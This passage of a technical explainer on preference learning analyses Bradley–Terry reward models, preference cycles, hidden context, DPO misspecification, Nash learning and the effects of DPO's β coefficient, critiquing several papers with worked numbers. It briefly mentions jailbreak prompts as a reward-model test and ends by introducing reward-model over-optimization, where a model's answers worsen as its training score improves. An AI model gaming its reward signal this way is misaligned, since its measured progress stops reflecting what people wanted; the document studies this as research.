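Pukdee and colleagues used this property to check the theorem on artificial data. They began with 16 items and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Then they added up to 20 cycles per prompt. Each cycle made A win more often against B, B against C and C against A. Every item gained as many wins in one comparison as it lost in another, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on both versions of the data.

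| Comparisons | Score error, no cycles | Score error, cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Probability error, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same target in both versions, but the predicted preferences remained much less accurate in the version with cycles. Developers can't detect this problem from the scores alone, so they would have to compare predicted win rates with observed ones, which requires several labels for the same pair.

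### How sampling ranks a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, every answer wins half its comparisons. The best fit gives the three answers equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair.

Now suppose judges compare A with B, and B with C, k times as often as they compare C with A. By symmetry, the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. Calling this gap g, the condition on win totals becomes

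k · ( 2/3 − σ(g) ) = σ(2g) − 1/3

| k | Gap g | Predicted share preferring A to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.13 | 43% | C, B, A |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | all equal |
| 2 | 0.17 | 58% | A, B, C |
| 10 | 0.52 | 74% | A, B, C |
| C and A never compared | 0.69 | 80% | A, B, C |

In every row, the true share of judges who prefer A to C is 33 percent. Nobody's preferences change from one row to the next, so the sampling alone produces the ranking. Training a language model on these scores magnifies the error. With k = 10 and β = 0.1, the gap of 1.03 between A and C multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than C by about 30,000, even though two thirds of judges prefer C. The same happens in DPO, because it minimizes the same loss with βΔ as the score gap.

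How answer pairs are sampled can affect a reward model's scores even with only two answers per prompt, because the model uses the same text features to score answers to different prompts. If judges prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to heavily formatted ones, and heavily formatted answers to brief ones, the model's ranking of the three styles depends on how often each pair of styles is compared in the data.

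### Borda counts

Condorcet's three voters showed that a group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Disagreement also affects the scores when the group has no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that if the pairs are a uniform random sample and the data are unlimited, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means an answer's average probability of beating the alternatives. This follows from the condition on win totals, because with equal sampling an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

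A Borda count can put the majority's favorite second. Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Sixty percent of annotators prefer A to both B and C. But B beats C every time and beats A 40 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 70 percent, compared with 60 percent for A. The Bradley–Terry fit also ranks B first and predicts that 58 percent of annotators prefer B to A.

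If C had not been among the answers, A would have come first. The order of two good answers can therefore depend on which poor answers the developers included. It can also depend on whether annotators are honest. Suppose the two annotators in the minority really rank the answers B, A, C. If they labeled honestly, A would average 80 percent and win. By claiming to prefer C to A, they make B win instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda rule, which reward learning inherits.

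### What comparisons hide about disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a reward model fails to learn the average benefit of an answer across everyone it affects. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most of the customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while the low-income minority depends on this information. If mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80 percent of users and raises it by 20 units for the rest, it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units. But the answer without the grants wins 80 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

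A better training method can't fix this with the same data. If the minority gained only 2 units instead of 20, every choice would stay the same, but the average benefit would be −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average benefits from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair. The learned order is correct if people's deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. That assumption fails in the Pell Grant example because opinions about one of the answers vary far more.

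The same data also don't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually undecided. If A beats B 60 percent of the time, each annotator may choose A 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of annotators may always choose it. Win rates also don't always reveal the mixture of rankings, as the earlier example of two opposed groups showed. Recording which annotator gave each label would help.

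Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version estimates a typical score and a spread, as in the general form of Thurstone's model. The other assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They also used the reward models to choose between safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

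| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, average | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, lowest 1 percent | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the results of scoring each answer by the bottom of its distribution, so an answer that one group of labels strongly opposes gets a low score. Compared with a single score, this roughly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered helpfulness by two points. Taking the average of the distribution did not help. In the version with a typical score and a spread, the text explained 89 percent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77 percent on the harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent on the combined data. Such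 a drop is a useful sign that a dataset mixes different criteria. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it does not show how a language model trained on their scores would behave.

### Cycles among majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward score one answer above another whenever most annotators prefer the first, which is a much weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model imposes. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three answers, so checking every set of three is enough.

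To find out how likely cycles are, they assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of all n answers and draws it independently at random. Under an assumption called impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. Under a more general assumption, annotators draw their rankings from the Plackett–Luce model described earlier, with every answer's worth between two fixed positive limits. In both cases, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

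1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. With enough answers, a cycle is almost certain.

If three annotators rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle only when the rankings match those of Condorcet's voters or the reverse. This happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent. Ten answers contain 120 triads, so we should expect between six and seven cycles. On average, though, 94 percent of the triads have no cycle, and a reward model can still order most pairs correctly. The theorem concerns whether a perfect reward exists, not how many preferences an imperfect one gets wrong.

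The assumptions about annotators also limit what the theorem implies about people in general. Under either assumption, the annotators' population fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Impartial culture makes every pair an even match, and the Plackett–Luce model implies the Bradley–Terry formula for any two answers. The cycles arise because the majorities in a finite group of annotators differ from those in the population. Liu and colleagues have shown that small panels will produce cyclic majorities, but showing that a whole population does would require different evidence.

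### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if reward learning can rank the majority's favorite second. They suggest that the usual practice of collecting one label per pair avoids the problem. Their analysis assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of answers to a prompt, and it allows the labels to form cycles. They prove that reward learning ranks an answer first if it beats all the others, and that it recovers the complete order if the labels form one. With one label per pair, an answer's win total is the number of answers it beat, so an answer that beat all the others has the highest total.

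The guarantee applies to the labels, not to the annotators who gave them. In the example with five annotators, a random annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and A to C with the same probability, while B always beats C. If a different random annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, B wins both of its own 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 percent of the time. Reward learning reproduces each set of labels faithfully, but it ranks A, the majority's favorite, first in only about a third of cases.

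The assumption also requires a label for every pair. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which labels all 6 to 36 pairs, but datasets with two answers per prompt meet the requirement only trivially, because there is just one pair. An answer that never loses violates Ford's condition, so the order may be right while the gaps between scores grow without limit.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental" because it comes from the cost of labels. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose training on the majority's choice for each pair instead of on every label. This ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote (the Copeland rule) and puts A first in the example. But a 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority then produce identical labels, so the reward model loses the information the extra labels gave about how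 large each majority was.

### When the language model cannot express the scores

A single score can also fail when the preferences have no cycles. DPO can reverse preferences if the language model cannot express the true score gaps. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* explains this by proving that DPO performs the same kind of projection as above. DPO finds the closest scores that the language model can express, weighting each pair by how often it occurs.

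In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model chooses each a third of the time. The language model has a single adjustable parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely, and vice versa. If almost all comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO matches the judges' preference for the first by setting βθ to 1. This also makes the second answer less likely, although it is the best of the three.

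The table shows where different methods end up when β = 1. RLHF here uses the correct rewards and the same one-parameter model. AuxDPO is the remedy the paper proposes.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | DPO | RLHF | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Second | 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

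DPO makes the best answer less likely and leaves the model worse than it was before training. The usual explanations don't apply, because the labels contain no errors, the data are unlimited and the reference model gives every answer a good chance. If all three pairs were equally common, DPO would set θ to about −0.43 and the best answer would become more likely. The direction of training therefore depends on how often each pair is compared, as it did for the cycle. RLHF avoids the reversal because it learns the rewards in a separate step and then takes into account the effects on all three answers.

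AuxDPO adds a separate adjustable number δ to the score of each answer in the training data. These numbers can account for preferences that the language model cannot express. Without restrictions, they could explain all the labels, and the language model would learn nothing. A penalty therefore restricts them to combinations that would not affect the first step of RLHF from the reference model. In the example, the first and second answers must have the same δ. Setting both to 1.5 and θ to −0.5 reproduces the rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly, so the mix of comparisons no longer matters as long as every pair occurs. The result still falls short of RLHF because the theory is an approximation for large β, where the model stays close to its starting point.

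In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy rose from 25.4 percent to 27.1 with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. IPO slightly outperformed AuxDPO with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B on a related test of whether a model gave the correct answer a higher score than a wrong one.

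These gains are large, but they don't establish that DPO did worse because of limited expressiveness. An extra number for each answer can also account for wrong labels or very strong preferences, which would help even a fully flexible model. It is also unclear how closely a language model with billions of parameters resembles a model with one parameter.

### Separating a ranking from its cycles

Some researchers keep the cycles and model them explicitly. Any table of log-odds between answers can be split into a ranking and a remainder:

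log-odds(A over B) = s_A − s_B + c_AB

where the remainders c for each answer add up to zero across its comparisons. Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. If every pair counts equally, s_A is the average of A's log-odds against all the answers, with a zero for A against itself.

Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C and 0 for A over C. The averages for A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The ranking part therefore accounts for log-odds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which leaves remainders of 1, 1 and −1. These remainders form a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with equal strength. For the two-in-three cycle above, all the averages are zero, so the ranking part is zero too. Bradley–Terry training on equally sampled pairs gives similar but not identical scores, because it matches average probabilities, not average log-odds. In this example, the gaps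 between adjacent scores are 0.44 instead of 0.5.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) uses a version of this result from game theory, which guarantees that the split is unique. This version averages uniformly over all possible representations of an answer. A different set of answers or different weights would give a different split, so the ranking part still depends on the choice of what to average over.

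### General preference models

To predict cycles for new answers, a model needs more than one number per answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each answer by a list of numbers and compute the log-odds from the two lists. In the simplest case, each answer is a direction on a circle, and

log-odds(A over B) = λ · sin(angle from A to B)

where λ sets the strength. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, and with λ = 0.8 each beats the next exactly two times in three. Longer lists combine several circles, and with enough of them the model can represent any table of log-odds. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the second number is the same for every answer.

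The general preference model has no position bias, because swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the result. A judge that reads both answers in one prompt can also express cycles, but it must run once for every pair. Comparing ten answers therefore takes 45 runs with such a judge and ten with the general preference model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, which rates each answer separately for qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They made four datasets full of cycles by letting different ratings decide different pairs. The model predicted 100 percent of the choices in all four, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted 50 to 63 percent. The most they could have predicted was 67 percent, because a single set of scores can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle. Zhang and colleagues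 instead compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. The test confirms that the general preference model can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary annotators produce them.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best general preference model scored 82.3 percent with a small base model, compared with 74.9 percent for Bradley–Terry. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with both kinds of preference model. After three rounds, the language models trained with the general preference model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in all four comparisons, but their length-corrected win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower and their answers were 17 to 65 percent longer. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from length.

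### The hybrid model

A circle has no room for an answer that beats every member of a cycle. If three answers are 120 degrees apart, a fourth in any direction fails to beat at least one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that lists of four or more numbers can represent some cases of this kind, but that no fixed length is enough for all of them. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the circular part:

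log-odds(A over B) = r_A − r_B + circular part

Because the circular part is bounded, a large enough score r puts an answer above any cycle.

One test used constructed data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Models first learned to recognize the best answer, which raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers per answer and ended with higher accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a model usually has to pick the best of four answers. The hybrid scored 57.6 percent there with a small base model, against 56.4 percent for the best alternative. With a larger base model, it scored 71.0 percent against 70.1. These gains are no bigger than the effects of minor design choices. For example, removing a constraint on the length of the lists raised one version of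 the hybrid to 71.3 percent with the larger base model.

The two parts also overlap in practice. The split is clean only if the lists of numbers average to zero, but Huang and colleagues measured averages of 0.13 and −0.51 for one trained model. They acknowledge that the circular part may therefore have learned some of the ranking.

The hybrid performed best in language-model training when Huang and colleagues introduced the cyclic part gradually. With this schedule, the trained model won 46.8 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while a model trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model on a standard schedule won 40.9 percent. But the gradual schedule gave the cyclic part a weight of zero in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, when the ranking part still had a weight of 1.58. The comparison also changed both the preference model and the schedule. For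 both reasons, it is weak evidence that modeling cycles improved the answers.

### Nash learning

Even a perfect model of cyclic preferences doesn't determine which answer a language model should write, because some other answer beats every candidate. Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed to treat the problem as a game. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language models each write an answer, and each tries to write the one that judges prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no opponent can beat more than half the time:

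max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

For the two-in-three cycle, the equilibrium is to write each of A, B and C a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that always wrote C. The equilibrium depends only on the win rates, so comparing one pair ten times as often does not change it if the estimates are accurate, though rarely compared pairs will have the least accurate estimates.

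The Nash equilibrium can differ sharply from a ranking by score. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time and C beats A 60 percent of the time. If each pair is sampled equally often, a reward model ranks A first because of its many wins against B. A policy at the Nash equilibrium produces C two thirds of the time, and A and B a sixth of the time each. It favors C because C usually beats A, which an opponent would otherwise play.

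Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium consists of a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by majority vote. Under their assumptions about annotators, the chance that such a winner exists falls toward zero as the number of answers, n, grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to keep a variety of answers and so preserve minority preferences, whereas RLHF without a penalty would settle on one answer.

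This advantage disappears when there is a majority winner, however narrow. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an answer that beats its three rivals with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote becomes the only answer the model writes. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with no equal scores, there is always a majority winner, so Nash learning also produces only one answer.

A small change in the preference data can also change the equilibrium sharply. With two answers, A and B, the equilibrium policy always chooses A if 51 percent of judges prefer it, and always chooses B if only 49 percent do. These results apply when the KL penalty is close to zero. In practice, Nash learning includes a larger penalty, which makes the switch gradual.

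## What the KL coefficient does in DPO

Nash learning and RLHF include the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective. DPO drops the term but keeps its coefficient, β, which has three effects in the DPO loss.

### Price, noise and step size

β is the price of moving away from the reference model, because the margin between two answers at the RLHF optimum is their score gap divided by the coefficient.

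β also depends on how noisy the judges are. Kruzhilov separates this from the price by writing λ for the coefficient of the RLHF penalty and s for the noise scale of the judgments. A judge then prefers the first answer with probability σ(gap/s). At the optimum the gap equals λΔ, so the probability is σ(λΔ/s), which is the DPO formula with

β = λ/s

The usual derivation sets s to 1, which makes β and λ equal. Comparisons can't determine either number separately, for the same reason that they can't determine the scale of the scores. Suppose the score gap is 1 and λ is 0.1, so the correct margin is 10 nats. If s is 1, 73 percent of judges prefer the higher-scored response, and DPO with β = 0.1 has its optimum at 10 nats. If the judges are half as noisy (s = 0.5), 88 percent prefer it, and the same β puts the optimum at 20 nats. Doubling β to 0.2 restores the margin of 10 nats.

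Finally, β multiplies every gradient. A pair's weight in each update is the size of its loss's slope, β·σ(−βΔ), which equals β/2 at the start of training, when Δ = 0. With plain gradient descent, a β ten times smaller makes the first steps ten times smaller. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the average size of the first gradients, divided by β, was constant to within about 2 percent across a twentyfold range of β.

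### Why a large β can be cautious or aggressive

Researchers disagree about whether a large β keeps the model close to the reference model or pushes it further away. In the derivation of DPO, a large β keeps it close by increasing the penalty for moving away. But He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, describe a large β as enforcing stronger updates and a small one as giving "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution." Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, likewise treats a large β as strong "alignment pressure."

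Both descriptions can be right, at different points in training. The table shows the size of the slope for a pair with one label.

| Margin Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At the start of training, the gradient from the pair is five times as large with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1. The gradients are equal at a margin of about 5 nats, and beyond that the smaller β gives the larger gradient. If 90 percent of judges agree on the pair, the best margins are 22 nats for β = 0.1 and 4.4 nats for β = 0.5. A short run of plain gradient descent can therefore move the model further with the larger β, while a long run moves it further with the smaller one.

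Pollanen gives a different reason, that β is inversely related to how strongly the model is kept close to the reference model. This is the opposite of the derivation, in which β multiplies the penalty for moving away from it.

### The dead zone and the peak

Kruzhilov derives a prediction from these opposing effects. In the stopping model described earlier, training on a pair ends when the slope falls below a threshold τ, which happens at a margin of (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1). The threshold represents everything that ends training in practice, including random variation between batches, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps.

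Since the slope is never larger than β/2, a β below 2τ puts it under the threshold from the start. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the final margin first rises with β and then falls. To find the peak, write v for β/τ − 1, which makes the margin log v / (τ(1 + v)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

log v = 1 + 1/v

The solution is v ≈ 3.6, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ, where the margin is about 0.28/τ.

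To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 36,000 pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning-rate schedule. In the main comparison, the final KL divergence per token was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 for β of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. At a divergence of 0.83, a token the trained model writes is typically 2.3 times as probable under that model as under the reference model. The table adds three values of β from a denser sweep, and its last column shows the stopping model's results with τ = 0.0006.

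| β | KL per token | Average margin on new pairs | Predicted margin for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The measurements rise and fall as predicted, but the predicted margins are too high because the formula describes a single pair trained until learning stops. Kruzhilov therefore multiplies the curve by a fitted factor of about 0.35. The location of the peak gives τ = 0.00060, and the shape of the curve gives 0.00064. Both estimates use the same runs, so their agreement is not an independent test.

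The dead zone is less convincing. With τ near 0.0006, it extends to β = 0.0012, so the run with β = 0.001 should not have left its starting point. But it reached a divergence of 0.35 per token, more than the 0.29 Kruzhilov measured at β = 0.02, which is well outside the zone. Kruzhilov acknowledges that the dead zone is not absolute and suggests that random variation can still move the model. But random variation should lower margins about as often as it raises them, and here the average margin rose by 28 nats toward the labels.

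Slow training can explain the small-β runs without the need for a threshold. A rough calculation from Kruzhilov's measurements supports this. At the start, the combined gradient of the margins in a batch had a length of about 250, and the learning rates of all the steps add up to about 0.91. While βΔ is small, each step raises the average margin by about β/2 times the learning rate times 250². The total over the run is 14 nats for β = 0.0005 and 28 nats for β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28. The match is partly luck, because the calculation treats a batch as a single pair and its gradient as constant. Still, it suggests that these runs had not stalled and needed more training.

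Kruzhilov gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.2. In these runs, that range lies above the β at which the peak occurs, and there a larger β kept the model closer to the reference model, as the derivation implies. But in the stopping model, the peak moves with the learning rate. Halving the rate doubles τ, which doubles the β at the peak.

### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. A margin of 100 nats with β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far. When β is small, even a large margin barely lowers the loss. At β = 0.001, a margin of 28 nats lowers it only from 0.693 to 0.679.

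Kruzhilov trained pairs of models with different values of β, scaling the learning rate inversely with β so that the product of β and the learning rate was the same in both runs. Within each pair, βΔ tended to follow a similar path.

| Dataset and model | β | Final validation loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.521 / 0.522 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.583 / 0.585 | 0.085 / 0.008 |
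| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.662 / 0.659 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 0.661 / 0.659 | 4.06 / 1.33 |

The losses agree closely at the end of training, but the divergences differ by factors of about 3 to 10. On HH-RLHF, the losses differed by up to 0.03 earlier in training, so matching the products does not guarantee the same loss curves.

The first pair of models in the table differed in answer quality as well as divergence. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.6 percent with β = 0.01 and 62.4 percent with β = 0.02. Their validation losses were almost the same, and a developer who chose between them by that measure would, if anything, have picked the worse model.

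Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

For the two margins above, this gives −38 and −19, so the model that has moved twice as far has a loss twice as far below zero. The slope is now σ(−βΔ), which starts at one half for any β. Neither change affects where the loss is lowest. In the stopping model, the dead zone and the peak disappear, and a smaller β always gives a larger margin. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, which keeps falling as Δ grows, and Kruzhilov found that training was less stable at that limit.

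With plain gradient descent, the rescaled loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by β, so there is no reason to expect better models from it. In eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, the rescaled loss had a length-controlled win rate of 55.5 percent and ordinary DPO had 54.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rescaled loss does let developers change β without inadvertently changing the step size. Sweeps of other methods can have the opposite problem, as in IPO, where the first slope is 1/β and a smaller β therefore enlarges the first steps.

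### What AdamW cancels

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If β halves every gradient, it halves both numbers and the step stays the same. To avoid division by zero, AdamW also adds a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. Writing m and v for the average and the typical size of the gradients with the factor β removed, the step is proportional to

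m / ( v + 10⁻⁸/β )

The constant matters only when β is tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, it halves the step size when β is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF. These thresholds fall much further as gradients grow during training. The estimate may be too low, because a run with β = 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback stayed near the reference model for six passes through the data, even though the formula implies that its initial steps were about 60 percent of full size.

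Even so, an ordinary β of 0.01 or more is roughly a thousand times too large for the constant to matter. AdamW therefore removes most of β's effect on the size of the first steps, and the dead zone in the HelpSteer3 runs is mainly a feature of plain gradient descent. β's other effects remain under AdamW, since β still determines the margin at which a pair's pull begins to weaken.

### Abrupt changes and path dependence

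Pollanen argues that a small change in β can abruptly change a model's abilities, much as a small change in temperature can freeze water. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run used AdamW for 200 steps on batches of four pairs, and most settings had a single random seed. Pollanen then tested the models on 14 probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, sycophancy (agreeing with false claims) and negation. A probe's score is the log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one.

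The main evidence is Mistral's average score on the three logic probes. It was −0.65 at β = 0.001, rose above zero at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and fell to −0.44 at 0.05. Pollanen calls the narrow positive range a "logic-positive pocket." Qwen's scores changed smoothly, and LLaMA's logic score stayed negative.

The pocket looks much less like a transition on closer inspection. From β = 0.008 to 0.020, the average ranges from −0.06 to +0.16 and crosses zero several times. Five seeds at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so differences of this size could easily be noise. The average also doesn't show which probes the model got right. One logic probe was positive at every β, one was never positive, and the third was positive only at β = 0.001. Mistral preferred the correct answer on one probe out of three inside the pocket, but on two at β = 0.001, where the average was lowest.

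Another experiment in the study shows how much single runs can mislead. In the main sweep, Mistral at β = 0.01 scored +0.04 on logic and +1.25 on sycophancy. Five runs with different seeds but the same β and number of steps averaged +0.29 on logic and −0.75 on sycophancy.

Those five runs were part of a test for path dependence, which Pollanen calls hysteresis. One group of runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, while the other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 more at β = 0.01.

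| Probes | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β did damage that a lower β could not undo. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and longer DPO training can make a model worse even if β stays the same. To separate the two explanations, the test needed a third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, and Pollanen reports none. A convincing test would also run the two stages in the opposite order.

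The evidence therefore doesn't justify the term "phase transition". Pollanen uses it to mean only a sharp change, high sensitivity to seeds and path dependence, and disclaims any deeper analogy with physics. Of these three properties, only sensitivity to seeds has good support, and mainly for Mistral, whose logic scores varied 27 times as much as LLaMA's at β = 0.006.

Pollanen also warns against choosing β by the training margin. For LLaMA, the final margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values. The warning is sound, but the correlation may have a simpler cause than damage from strong training. Pollanen does not state whether the margin includes the factor β. If it does, as in DPO's implicit rewards, margins from different values of β are no more comparable than losses. Dividing by β would then convert Mistral's reported margins of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3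 at β = 0.1 to 2,800 and 83 nats, so the run under the strongest "pressure", at β = 0.1, would have moved least.

### A different β for each pair

If preferences differ in strength and reliability, a single β may suit only some of them. *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β during training according to the quality of the data and the difficulty of the examples. He and colleagues instead set a value for each pair before training. Three language models rate how large the difference between the two answers is, m, and how confident they are that the label is right, c, both from 0 to 1. The pair's coefficient is then

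β = 0.03 + 0.27 · m · c

A clear safety failure with m = c = 0.9 gets a β of 0.25, while a stylistic difference with m = 0.2 and c = 0.5 gets 0.057. He and colleagues want the safety pair to influence the model more, and at the start of training its weight in the gradient is over four times as large. AdamW cannot cancel this difference, because it rescales the combined gradient and not each pair's share of it. But the weights become equal when both pairs reach a margin of about 10 nats, and above that the stylistic pair has the larger weight. If 90 percent of judges agreed on each pair, the best margins would be 9 nats for the safety pair and 39 nats for the stylistic pair.

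The formula β = λ/s justifies a larger β when judges are more reliable, because s is then smaller. A larger difference between the answers should increase the margin, but it is no reason to raise β. Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight would emphasize the pair without lowering the margin at which its effect on training weakens. He et al. prove that such weights are not equivalent to separate values of β, and they present this difference as an advantage of their method.

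Four models were trained on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and compared by their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The default schedule combines all three raters, each with three prompts.

| Model | Before DPO | Random β per pair | Best single β | Default schedule | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81% | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96% | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
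| Mistral-7B | 13.68% | not reported | 32.57% | not reported | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65% | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default schedule was slightly worse than the best single β on all three models where He and colleagues tested it. The best schedule beat ordinary DPO on two of the four models, but they chose it from at least nine schedules by its benchmark score, while ordinary DPO had only three values of β to choose from. The default schedule did beat random values, which suggests that the ratings carry some information. Shuffling the same coefficients among the pairs would have been a better control, because the random values may also have had a different average. Per-pair β requires rating every pair, and the results support it as a way to avoid a sweep for each model, but not as a way to get better models.

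### Over-optimization

If β lets the model move far from its reference model, its answers can get worse even as the training objective improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for training with a separate reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human raters, trained a second on its labels, and then optimized against the second. They could then track how the score from the first changed as optimization continued, without collecting new human judgments.

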